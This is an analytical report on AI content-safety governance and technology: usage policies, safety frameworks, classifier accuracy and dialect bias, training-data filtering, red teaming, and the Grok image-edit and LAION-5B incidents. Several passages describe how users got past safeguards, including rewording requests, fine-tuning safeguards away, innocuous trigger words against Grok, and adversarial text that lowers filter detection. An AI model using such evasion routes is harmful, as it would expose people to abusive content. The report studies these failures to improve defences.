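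The number of uses the policies prohibited varied widely. Anthropic named 69, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi six. Open-weight developers named 24.5 on average, and the others named 20. One explanation Klyman offers is that a prohibition is less of a burden on a developer that can't enforce it against individuals anyway.

Some gaps concerned serious harms. Only four developers explicitly prohibited content that promotes eating disorders. The differences between developers' rules also made enforcement harder for companies that host other developers' models. Amazon's cloud service, for example, offered models from at least seven developers with substantially different rules. It could either build separate enforcement for each model or apply the strictest rule to all of them. Klyman found little evidence that such companies enforced the developers'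 rules.

Enforcement was difficult even for a developer that ran its own model. Users could get round safeguards by rephrasing a request, or remove some by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own examples). Open-weight developers also had a legal problem, because their restrictions usually form part of a copyright licence and it was unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. Companies that used the models would probably still comply because their lawyers dislike risk, but fraudsters would not have that reason to comply.

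Klyman also argued that these policies shift responsibility to people who can't handle it. Holding a user responsible makes some sense when they spread self-harm content maliciously, but very little when they are a suicidal teenager who has turned to a chatbot for help. Banning the teenager's account for discussing suicide would enforce the rule but might leave them worse off.

### What strict enforcement costs

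Stricter enforcement would not solve all these problems, because acceptable use policies also prohibit some beneficial uses. Klyman gives the example of organisations that need frank information about illegal drugs to help drug users avoid overdoses. Sex workers might want a chatbot to answer clients for them to reduce their exposure to harassment. Meta's policy for Llama 2 barred uses that risked death or bodily harm, including operating heavy machinery, which could plausibly have prohibited a company from using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands.

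Researchers face a related problem because testing a safeguard means asking for things the policy forbids. None of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to punish this work. Strict enforcement also requires close monitoring of conversations, which intrudes on privacy when people tell chatbots about their health or their marriages.

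The public had little way to judge whether companies had struck a reasonable balance, because without enforcement figures it couldn't tell whether a policy deterred abuse or went unenforced. Of 14 developers that supplied information for a transparency index, 10 disclosed some detail about enforcement, eight said whether users could appeal and seven said whether they gave users reasons for enforcement actions. Klyman notes that Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

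### What has changed since then

OpenAI's current policy fills some of the gaps that existed in 2024. It now names non-consensual intimate content and the promotion of disordered eating, and has a long section on children that covers grooming, sexualised images and dangerous challenges. The company says that users can appeal and that it reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

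The position of researchers hasn't clearly improved. OpenAI now lists "unsolicited safety testing" among prohibited uses, next to circumventing its safeguards. A researcher who tests uninvited whether ChatGPT gives a suicidal teenager a crisis line could therefore lose their account. The rule has a rationale, since an abuser can claim to be a researcher, but OpenAI could address that by registering researchers. The policy has no general exemption for them, though it allows case-by-case exceptions for approved partners.

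Companies also use these policies to protect their business. In 2024, most of the 30 developers prohibited customers from building competing services or training other models on their output. OpenAI has since detailed its version, extending it to labels, rankings and rewards that someone might use to train a rival model. It argues that such training can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a fair safety concern, but the rule covers only models meant as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own, so it also protects the company from competition.

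### Frontier safety frameworks

Unlike most acceptable use policies, frontier safety frameworks set a condition that the company itself must meet. The company names a dangerous capability, tests whether a new model has it, and commits to particular safeguards if it does. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. Given suitable tools, the model can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance.

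Companies' frameworks track only a few capabilities. OpenAI's, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Most other companies' lists are similar, although Google added harmful manipulation in September 2025. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also describes this focus on a few severe risks, with less emphasis on harms such as non-consensual intimate imagery.

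AI companies' frontier safety frameworks score poorly as risk management. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. The assessment didn't measure content safety, so a higher score would not necessarily mean better protection from harmful content.

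One defence of these frameworks is that companies wrote them for catastrophes and deal with everything else in other documents. OpenAI explicitly divides its documents this way: the Preparedness Framework covers risks from frontier capabilities, the Model Spec covers everyday behaviour, and the usage policies cover what people do with the products. The division is sensible because a capability threshold is useful for something models can't yet do, whereas image generators have been able to make fake nude pictures for years. Adding fraud and harassment to a framework for biological weapons might also distract the people working on weapons risks.

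The defence explains why the frameworks omit these harms, but it doesn't show that usage policies are an adequate substitute. A rule against making the classmate's picture doesn't oblige the company to test its image generator for that use, or to delay release if the generator fails the test. Companies may do both, and the other documents in the table show they do some of this, but their strongest public commitments about release concern other harms. In the EU, the ban on sexual deepfakes now imposes a legal condition on release.

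### Products built on another company's model

When a business builds an app on a model through an API, the model's developer may never deal with the app's users. OpenAI points out that the model can't determine whether such an app has a separate end user, or what that person sees. A wellness app with a chatbot for teenagers could therefore depend on safeguards from a company that doesn't know teenagers are using it.

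*Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, which the think tank Center for American Progress published in February 2024, found that developers applied some filtering and offered feedback buttons in their own chatbots but required almost nothing from other companies. Microsoft was the exception. It made a content filter compulsory and required some safeguards, but didn't explain clearly how customers should meet these requirements.

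Even written rules were hard to enforce. OpenAI opened a store for customised chatbots in January 2024 and prohibited those dedicated to romantic companionship. Within two days, the store had hundreds of "AI girlfriend" bots, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI could see these bots far more easily than apps running on other companies' websites, because they were in its own store.

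Six months later, the Center for American Progress checked the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and found that none had made the recommended changes (*To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards*, 2024). The follow-up focused on four of these changes: user reporting, safety tools, transparency reports and documentation. There has since been some progress on all four, but the central request remains unmet for most of them.

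Reporting directly to the model's developer was possible but inconvenient in 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft had web forms that anybody could use, but people first had to work out whose model the app used and then find the form. Google Play required Android apps with generative AI to include a reporting feature, but neither Google Play, Microsoft nor OpenAI required app owners to forward complaints to the model's developer. In its November 2026 usage policies, OpenAI still doesn't require app owners to forward complaints or tell them to link to its own form. Microsoft asks customers in its code of conduct to provide feedback channels, but the feedback goes to the customer rather than to Microsoft.

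The Center for American Progress found that all six developers had safety tools and at least three offered them free, but it objected that deployers could leave them off. Only Microsoft reviewed requests to weaken its abuse monitoring, using a detailed application form and a list of seven narrow uses it might approve. OpenAI now says it gives developers "practical moderation tools", but using them is still optional. Google has moved further from the recommendation. By early 2026, its documentation for newer Gemini models listed the adjustable filters for harassment, hate, sexual and dangerous content as "off" by default, while protection against content that endangers children always stayed on.

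The Center for American Progress proposed that filters start switched on and that deployers give the developer a reason for turning them off. This would still let deployers choose, and there are decent reasons to let them. A tool for training moderators has to handle abusive text, and a filter suited to a children's app would be too strict for a crime novelist's writing assistant. Developers also build safety training into the model, so a product with its filter off still has some protection. The writing assistant's owner could give a reason in an afternoon, and the developer would then know that the product exists.

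OpenAI used to have stricter controls. Until October 2022, businesses had to wait for its approval before launching an app. They had to register their apps until 9 November 2022, when OpenAI replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. ChatGPT launched three weeks later. Reviewing every app by hand would probably have become impossible as the number grew, and compulsory approval gives an AI developer a lot of power over its customers. The Center for American Progress cites Apple's App Store as a warning about harm to competition, and Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal as a warning about too little supervision.

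Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has again required prior review, but only for services that give third parties direct access to its models. It exempts applications that use a model only to power their own features, so the teenagers' wellness app would not need approval. Anthropic, by contrast, asks organisations whose products serve minors to add safeguards such as age checks, content moderation and ways to report problems. This depends on the organisation admitting that its users are minors.

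The Center for American Progress wanted companies to publish figures on violations and on action taken against users and deployers. In 2024, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic published reports on their models' capabilities but no counts of violations, and OpenAI had reported only on covert influence campaigns. Anthropic has since begun publishing totals for banned accounts and successful appeals. The totals don't include how many businesses lost access, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic enforces its rules against business customers as readily as against individuals.

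Documentation was the easiest of the four problems to fix. In 2024, deployers had to piece together their duties from legal terms, help pages and technical references, and the getting-started guides didn't cover responsible use. OpenAI now links to its moderation tools from the usage policies, which every customer must follow. Better documentation helps conscientious deployers but has little effect on those that don't want to comply.

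The Center for American Progress also asked for appeals with timely human review. OpenAI's appeals form covers only OpenAI's own decisions. If the crime novelist uses a writing app built on an OpenAI model and the app's owner suspends her, she can appeal only if the owner offers a way to do so.

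## Experiments on filters, data screening and testing

Almost every framework compared so far recommends filters and red teaming, and many add training-data screening. Researchers have tested all three. On English test sets, the best filters catch most harmful messages, but they do much worse on indirect wording, some dialects and rules they weren't trained on. Because abuse is probably rare in ordinary traffic, even a good filter can flag far more harmless messages than harmful ones. Removing dangerous material from training data can prevent a model from learning a technical subject, though there is less reason to expect it to stop scams or harassment.

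### How a safety classifier works

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a free safety classifier that the AI company Reflection built to review logged chatbot conversations. The classifier is based on a policy that covers 14 categories of harm, including fraud, self-harm and sexual content.

The developers then need labelled examples, which are messages already marked as harmless or as breaking a particular rule. Reflection used about 60,000 records labelled by a panel of language models. On a sample of several thousand, the panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. For another 107,000 unlabelled records, a larger model estimated the probability of each category. Training brings the classifier's output close to these labels and probabilities, so the classifier can also learn any mistakes in them.

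The finished classifier scores each new message from 0 to 1 in every category. A question about what a bank's fraud department would say to a worried customer might score 0.4 for fraud and close to 0 in the other categories.

The company then chooses a threshold. By default, Iris flags a message when any category reaches 0.5, so it would let that question through. At a threshold of 0.3, it would flag the question, along with more of the bank's training material.

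Finally, the company decides what a flag triggers. It can block the exchange, show a crisis line or send the conversation to a reviewer. The sensible threshold depends on this choice. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need one does little harm, so a low threshold for flagging self-harm is reasonable. Wrongly suspending a crime novelist does more harm, so suspension calls for a higher threshold.

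### Recall, false positives and precision

Three measures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and it depends on how common harmful messages are.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) break its policy. A filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% correctly flags 950 of those 1,000. It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. The table compares this result with the result at a higher threshold, which lowers both rates.

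| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correct flags | 950 | 800 |
| Wrong flags | 9,990 | 999 |
| Policy-breaking requests missed | 50 | 200 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 44% |

The higher threshold misses 150 more policy-breaking requests but avoids 8,991 wrong flags. If a flag only sends a conversation to a large review team, the lower threshold may be worth the extra work. If a flag suspends the account automatically, the lower threshold would cause more than ten wrongful suspensions for every justified one (assuming each request came from a different person).

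If *p* is the share of requests that break policy, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, harmless requests are so numerous that they account for most of the flags even if *f* is small. If 10% of requests broke policy, the same filter at the lower threshold would have a precision of about 91%.

Test sets tend to contain a far higher share of harmful requests than real traffic is likely to. In Reflection's test set, 1,479 of the 3,195 requests (46%) are harmful. With a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 5% of the harmless requests, Iris caught 1,162 of the harmful ones, so about 93% of its flags were correct, but this figure is not a forecast for real traffic. At the same rates, the million requests would produce 786 correct flags and 49,950 wrong ones, a precision of about 1.5%. Precision on real traffic would probably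 be higher than that, because the test includes deliberately borderline harmless requests, which are unlike most people's questions to a chatbot.

### Results on English text

Most studies summarise their results as F1, which combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Like precision, F1 depends on the mix of messages. The lower threshold in the table would have an F1 of only 16% on the million requests.

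Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris with seven other open models on Reflection's English test set. Iris had the highest F1, 88.8% on requests and 89.0% on responses. At their default settings, the models wrongly flagged between 4.8% and 29.3% of the harmless requests. A product might not refuse all of those requests, since its owner decides what happens when one is flagged.

The 29.3% came from Qwen3Guard, a classifier that sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe, when the researchers counted "controversial" messages as harmful. The figure fell to 5.9% when they counted those messages as safe. Part of the apparent difference in quality between filters therefore comes from different policies on what counts as harmful.

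Models with similar F1 scores also performed very differently when wrong flags had to stay rare. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that the researchers gave the same policy, almost matched Iris on requests, with an F1 of 88.5%. But when each model could flag no more than 5% of harmless requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek only 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores clustered near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold enough to meet the limit discarded many correct flags. At a 10% limit, the two were nearly level. Which filter is better therefore depends on how many wrong flags a company can handle.

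Iris beat Shieldstral, a much smaller classifier from the French company Mistral, by 15 F1 points on Reflection's requests. That comparison favoured Iris somewhat, because Reflection wrote the policy, trained Iris on it and built the test around it. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, the two classifiers scored almost the same (81.6% for Iris and 81.9% for Shieldstral).

Public test sets also have faults. Ovalle and colleagues excluded 16% of their test requests from some comparisons because two language models both classified the labels as contradicting Reflection's policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on another open classifier, found that an English benchmark systematically labelled harmless content as harmful, which makes filters appear to miss more harmful content than they do. Many models also score above 95% on several public sets, so these sets no longer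 distinguish good filters from very good ones.

It helps to check the response as well as the request. At the 5% limit, Iris caught 75.3% of harmful requests about self-harm but 93.2% of harmful responses. For fraud, it caught 87.5% of harmful requests and all 75 harmful responses. This is roughly as expected, since a finished scam script has fewer possible purposes than a question about bank calls.

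Some tests check for excessive caution. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses it to detect filters that react to such words without regard to context, as the image generator that refused the word "cervix" did.

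### Fixed categories or written rules

Iris learns its policy during training, so a company that wants a substantially different policy has to retrain it. Other models read a written policy at run time, together with the message. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the Ant Group model in *SingGuard* (2026) both work this way. A swimwear shop could allow swimsuit pictures and a children's app could forbid them, both using the same model.

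To teach SingGuard to follow whatever policy it is given, its developers showed it the same content under different policies. They would narrow a rule or add an exemption, then change the correct answer to match. When rules changed in testing, SingGuard was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for an ordinary model of similar size. With errors in about a quarter of cases, it would still need close supervision. Long policies make the task harder. *LPG* (2026) describes a test set in which each example comes with 13.8 rules on average, and as many as 91, of which only a few apply.

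Applying written policies also takes more computation. In Reflection's measurements, gpt-oss-safeguard used about three times as much per message as Iris, and the general-purpose models used 5 to 14 times as much. Much of the extra computation comes from reading the policy and writing out reasoning before the verdict. SingGuard has a mode that limits this extra work by giving a quick verdict first and reasoning further only if its confidence is low. Confidence here is the probability of the chosen verdict divided by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe".

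In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches in 13 language settings. They extracted rules from 17 regulatory sources and used language models to write test messages in each language, without translation. "Plain" requests state their purpose fairly openly, while "reworded" ones use professional or bureaucratic language. The harmless reworded requests mention dangerous things for legitimate reasons. The table gives results for five of the filters.

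| Filter | How it gets its policy | Recall, plain | False positives, plain | Recall, reworded | False positives, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Training | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Training | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Training | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Written rule | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
| BabelGuard-7B | Written rule | 99% | 6% | 97% | 19% |

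The written-rule models look far better, but the comparison favours them. The researchers gave them the relevant rule with every message and had trained their own model, BabelGuard, on data from the same benchmark. Some of the rules also concern how companies develop and deploy AI, which a filter for hate speech or violence isn't designed to detect. On six older multilingual benchmarks, PolyGuard, a fixed classifier, had an average F1 of 77%, compared with 71% for gpt-oss-safeguard, so a fixed classifier can evidently do well when the test resembles its own categories.

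The drop between plain and reworded requests is more worrying for anyone relying on a filter, because people can write like an official without being skilled attackers. Fraudsters who impersonate banks already do so regularly.

### Languages and dialects

Filters can respond to the form of a message as well as its meaning. The HaloGuard report describes how non-Latin script alone can raise a classifier's harm score, and HaloGuard's developers built their multilingual training data to remove this effect. In other cases, filters miss more harmful content outside English. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma-27B, a Google classifier, flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English, 3% in Urdu and none in Igbo. Because it flagged so few even in English, the main problem was probably that the classifier barely covered misinformation.

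Differences within English can be just as large. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators in five dialects, producing 23,080 paired prompts. One harmless prompt describes a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. An open-source filter called NSFW-T scored it 0.07 in standard American English and 0.69 in African American English, above the threshold of 0.5.

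NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of all harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate for Jamaican English was only about 8%, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the higher rates. OpenAI's moderation service almost never flagged harmless prompts, but it caught only 30.0% of harmful ones in standard English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

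The researchers then checked whether any unusual spelling would have had the same effect. They added random typos to the standard prompts until their similarity scores against the originals roughly matched those of the dialect versions. The typos barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, which suggests that the filter had learned to associate features of certain dialects with harmful content.

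The remedy may require only a little dialect data. Kim and colleagues retrained the same kind of classifier on standard English alone, and accuracy for the worst-served group fell to 68%. When dialect examples made up 1% of the training data, the gap in false positives almost disappeared. But they tested only one type of classifier, and no native speakers checked the machine-generated dialect examples, which may contain stereotypes.

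Chatbots' own refusals follow a different pattern from filters. Earlier studies found that chatbots refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training data, such as Swahili. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 combinations of models and settings in ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two of the combinations were less safe in English than in the languages with little training data, including all 16 that used xAI's Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Answers in the languages with little training data also varied more when the researchers repeated a prompt, so testing each prompt only once can easily give misleading results.

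### Images, and what "safe" means

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proposes definitions for judging an image generator together with its filters. It defines the safe rate as the share of images generated from a fixed set of prompts that are not harmful. If 40 of 2,000 images are harmful, the safe rate is 98%. A company can set a minimum safe rate for the whole system and another for each kind of harm.

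A product can reach a high safe rate by treating some people badly, for instance by refusing most requests that mention them. Hao and colleagues therefore add four measures of fairness:

- *Diversity of representation.* Pictures of a "CEO" should not all show the same kind of person. The measure is entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of pictures showing group *i*. It is zero when every picture shows one group and highest when all groups appear equally often.
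- *Equal treatment.* A prompt for "Asian people at church" should fail about as often as one for "people at church".
- *Stereotype amplification.* Prompts containing the word "lesbian" should not mostly produce sexual pictures.
- *Counterfactual fairness.* Pictures of a "female CEO" should be no more sexual than pictures of a "male CEO".

They also define metric equity, meaning that a product's measures of success should hold for all groups of users. If success is measured by how often users get a picture at all, prompts that mention non-Western clothing should succeed as often as those that mention Western clothing. By that standard, a filter that refuses harmless requests in Chicano English nearly three times as often as in standard English fails badly, whatever its safe rate.

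A safe rate depends on which images are judged harmful, and automated checkers vary a lot in how often they agree with human judgement. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three checkers with human judgements of 400 generated images. The checkers agreed with people on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images.

Clear cases are easier to classify. *KidsNanny* (2026) tested several models on 11,685 photographs without any people in them, and all the models correctly passed about 99%. At that rate, an app that processed a million such photographs a day would wrongly flag about 10,000.

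Pictures combined with text are harder still to screen, because each part can be harmless alone. For example, a school portrait paired with the question "Where does she live?" could help a stalker. SingGuard includes such cases in its own benchmark. On eight public benchmarks that combine pictures and text, its largest model averaged an F1 of 91%, but its scores ranged from 79% to 99%, so the average is a poor guide to how well it detects any particular kind of abuse.

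### Removing material from training data

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave off its filter, because the filter is separate from the model. Screening the training data could be more durable, because a model can't reproduce information it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* on text related to biological weapons.

Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text. They first used a keyword list to flag documents containing at least two suspicious terms. The stricter method removed all flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. The milder method passed the flagged documents in the final phase to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones and reduced the share removed to about 5%. Filtering used less than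 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the risky subjects. When they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not noticeably decline.

Fine-tuning did not easily restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards. But each of these attacks took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the experiment doesn't show what a patient, well-funded group could achieve. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and every defence the researchers tried failed when they combined such prompts with fine-tuning.

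In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove a model's medical ability while preserving its ability in biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual tokens from the training data damaged biology less than removing whole documents. In their largest models, token filtering brought scores on medical exam questions down to around chance, reduced biology ability slightly, and had no visible effect on other subjects.

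A model trained on unfiltered data matched the token-filtered model on medical text with only one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and matched a document-filtered model with about one-thirtieth. Fine-tuning could restore the medical ability, but the token-filtered model needed about 13 times as much fine-tuning text as a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after training.

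These results are strong for technical knowledge, but most content safety problems are not about it. A model that can write a polite letter from a bank can probably write a fraudulent one, and no developer would remove all polite letters from the training data to prevent this.

Toxic language is a difficult case too. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text produced less of it but were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. They suggest that a model can easily learn to refuse a subject it has never seen, whereas toxic messages consist largely of words it has seen in harmless contexts. By the same logic, although neither team tested this, a developer that removed every discussion of suicide from the training data might make its chatbot worse at recognising a teenager in danger.

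Data screening looks more promising in the case of the classmate's picture. Hao and colleagues point out that an image generator may be much less able to produce sexually explicit images if its training set contains none. The biology and medicine experiments used only text, so they don't show how much fine-tuning would undo the effect of such screening in an image generator.

Screening can also remove the wrong material. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that training-data filters disproportionately discard African American English, which makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Given Kim and colleagues' findings on unbalanced training data, a developer that screens text with a biased filter risks making its next filter more biased.

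### What red teaming finds and misses

Red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but can't prove that none remain. Automation lets testers try far more requests than a few people could on their own. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) used a language model to expand a set of human-written test prompts for image generators, and three automated classifiers to judge the resulting pictures. Any errors in the classifiers carry over into the results, so a success rate means little if it is based on a classifier that matches human judgments on only 59% of pictures.

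Testers mostly find the kinds of harm they set out to find. According to *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026), safety benchmarks for image generators concentrate on conventional harms such as sex and violence. They can miss a harmless-looking picture that presents a false claim as fact, such as a realistic photograph of a flood that never happened. A nudity detector would pass that picture, as would most human reviewers told to look for gore.

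The number of attempts per harm also matters. Hao and colleagues used 10,226 prompts, a little over half of which were adversarial. These included 777 aimed at hateful content but only 203 at sexually explicit content. A company worried about fake nude pictures would want a larger share of sexually explicit prompts. The law prevents most companies from testing directly for child sexual abuse material.

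Filters also catch less when people deliberately try to get past them. When Zhao and colleagues added adversarial text to the reworded harmful requests, gpt-oss-safeguard's detection rate fell from 72% to 43%. Most of the fixed classifiers had already missed the great majority of the reworded requests, so their detection rates could not fall much further. Ansari (2026) similarly concludes in *Beyond Training* that run-time safeguards in general work if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. Fine-tuning removes safeguards built into the model, but controls outside it, such as account bans, can survive as long as the company still runs the service.

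### From test sets to real users

Laboratory tests score messages one at a time, so they can't show whether a company would spot the thirty accounts asking for bank scripts. Iris also considers earlier turns in the same conversation, but it doesn't compare accounts. Similarly, a conversation may fail a suicidal teenager even if no single sentence in it breaks a rule.

Real users whose requests fail may rephrase them, give up or switch to an open-weight model without a filter. A fixed list of prompts can't show how many people do each of these things, or whether a teenager who sees a crisis line number calls it. Language models write many of the test messages, and people in distress may write quite differently.

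Ovalle and colleagues advise choosing thresholds on a labelled sample of a team's own conversations, because false positive rates in use may differ from those in the test. A team can also estimate precision fairly easily from its own traffic, since reviewers only have to read a sample of the flagged messages.

Recall is much harder to estimate, because the harmful requests that a filter misses are mixed in with all the others it didn't flag. In the example of a million requests, the filter with 95% recall leaves 50 harmful requests among the 989,060 it didn't flag. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those at random would find an average of about 0.5 harmful requests. With the 80% filter, they would find an average of about two. A company could therefore pay for 10,000 careful reviews and still be unable to tell which of the two filters it had.

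## What deployed systems have shown

In the best-documented failures of deployed AI systems, a relevant safeguard usually existed but was weak or came too late. xAI says its image editor had safeguards when people used it to undress strangers in photographs. OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of a teenager's messages before he died, according to his parents' lawsuit. The frequency of such failures is much harder to establish. The most quoted figure, a US count of AI-related reports of child sexual exploitation, rose more than twentyfold in 2025. Most of that rise came from Amazon, which scanned its training data and submitted over a million reports, nearly all of them false alarms.

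### Sexualised image edits with Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, runs inside the social network X, which has the same parent company. In spring 2025 xAI let users ask the @Grok account to edit pictures, and in July it introduced a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Within days, users were turning ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised ones. Anything the @Grok account made in a public thread was public by default. The companies blamed "adversarial users" who got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". This chronology comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

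The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December. It judged about 65% of the sample to be sexualised, which implies about 3 million across all the images. The New York Times (2026) counted only sexualised images of women and estimated at least 1.8 million, or 41% of posts. Its reporters had two AI models analyse 525,000 images and then checked a selection by hand (*Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*). CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about a person's age or what counts as sexualised could add further error.

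Later accounts often overstated these estimates. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images. The AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), calls all 3 million images non-consensual. But according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH had not examined the prompts, the original photographs or whether anyone had consented. Some of the images may have shown invented people or the users themselves, and a sexualised image of a child does not always meet the legal definition of CSAM. The abuse was plainly widespread, but these estimates do not measure how many images were illegal.

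The companies say they began investigating on 28 December. In early January, news reports including *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the Grok account admitting "lapses in safeguards". The account's replies to users are written by a chatbot, so the post is poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew. X limited image generation to paying users around 8 January and blocked more kinds of edit on 14 January. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

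The restrictions seem to have quickly reduced the number of new sexualized images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of some 20,000 images from the last week of December. By 13 and 14 January, the share in the group's samples was close to 10%. The paywall also changed who was using the tool, so the comparison is not controlled, and minimal attire is not the same as abuse. Still, such a large fall within two weeks suggests that xAI could have launched the button with much stronger safeguards. Tighter filters don't remove old images, however. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that still found explicit material on Grok's platform in June.

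Canada's privacy commissioner issued formal findings that month on X Corp. and xAI, which had argued that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this argument because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. It also found that they had no valid consent from the people in the pictures. It accepted that the companies now had several layers of safeguards but found that they had not shown these to be effective, so it left the complaint unresolved. According to Mondaq, xAI finished the privacy impact assessment for its image model in March 2026, eight months after launch. The commissioner says in BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* that the safeguards "should’ve been put in place at the outset". In its news release, the office asks for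 the power to issue fines and binding orders.

User reports accounted for very few removals. By 6 March, X had taken down 126 posts containing CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery after reports from users in Canada. That is far below the estimates in the millions, although those are worldwide. xAI told the commissioner that it could not reliably produce a similar figure for its separate Grok app. If the student had used that app, the classmate might never have seen the picture and so could not have reported it.

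The UK and European Commission investigations are still open. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the UK regulator narrowed its case in October to illegal content and has made no finding on it. Ofcom had already decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok, and that X had classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She also mentions a lawsuit alleging that xAI trained on CSAM.

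### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web, which the German nonprofit LAION published in 2022. Developers download the images to train models, and the makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator, used part of the list. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the list. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them.

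Thiel had to do this without looking at the images. He used LAION's scores for sexual content to choose candidate images, which he checked with a hash-matching service. He then searched for entries that resembled the matches, and child-protection specialists checked the results. His count is probably too low, because many links were dead by then and hash matching misses uncatalogued material.

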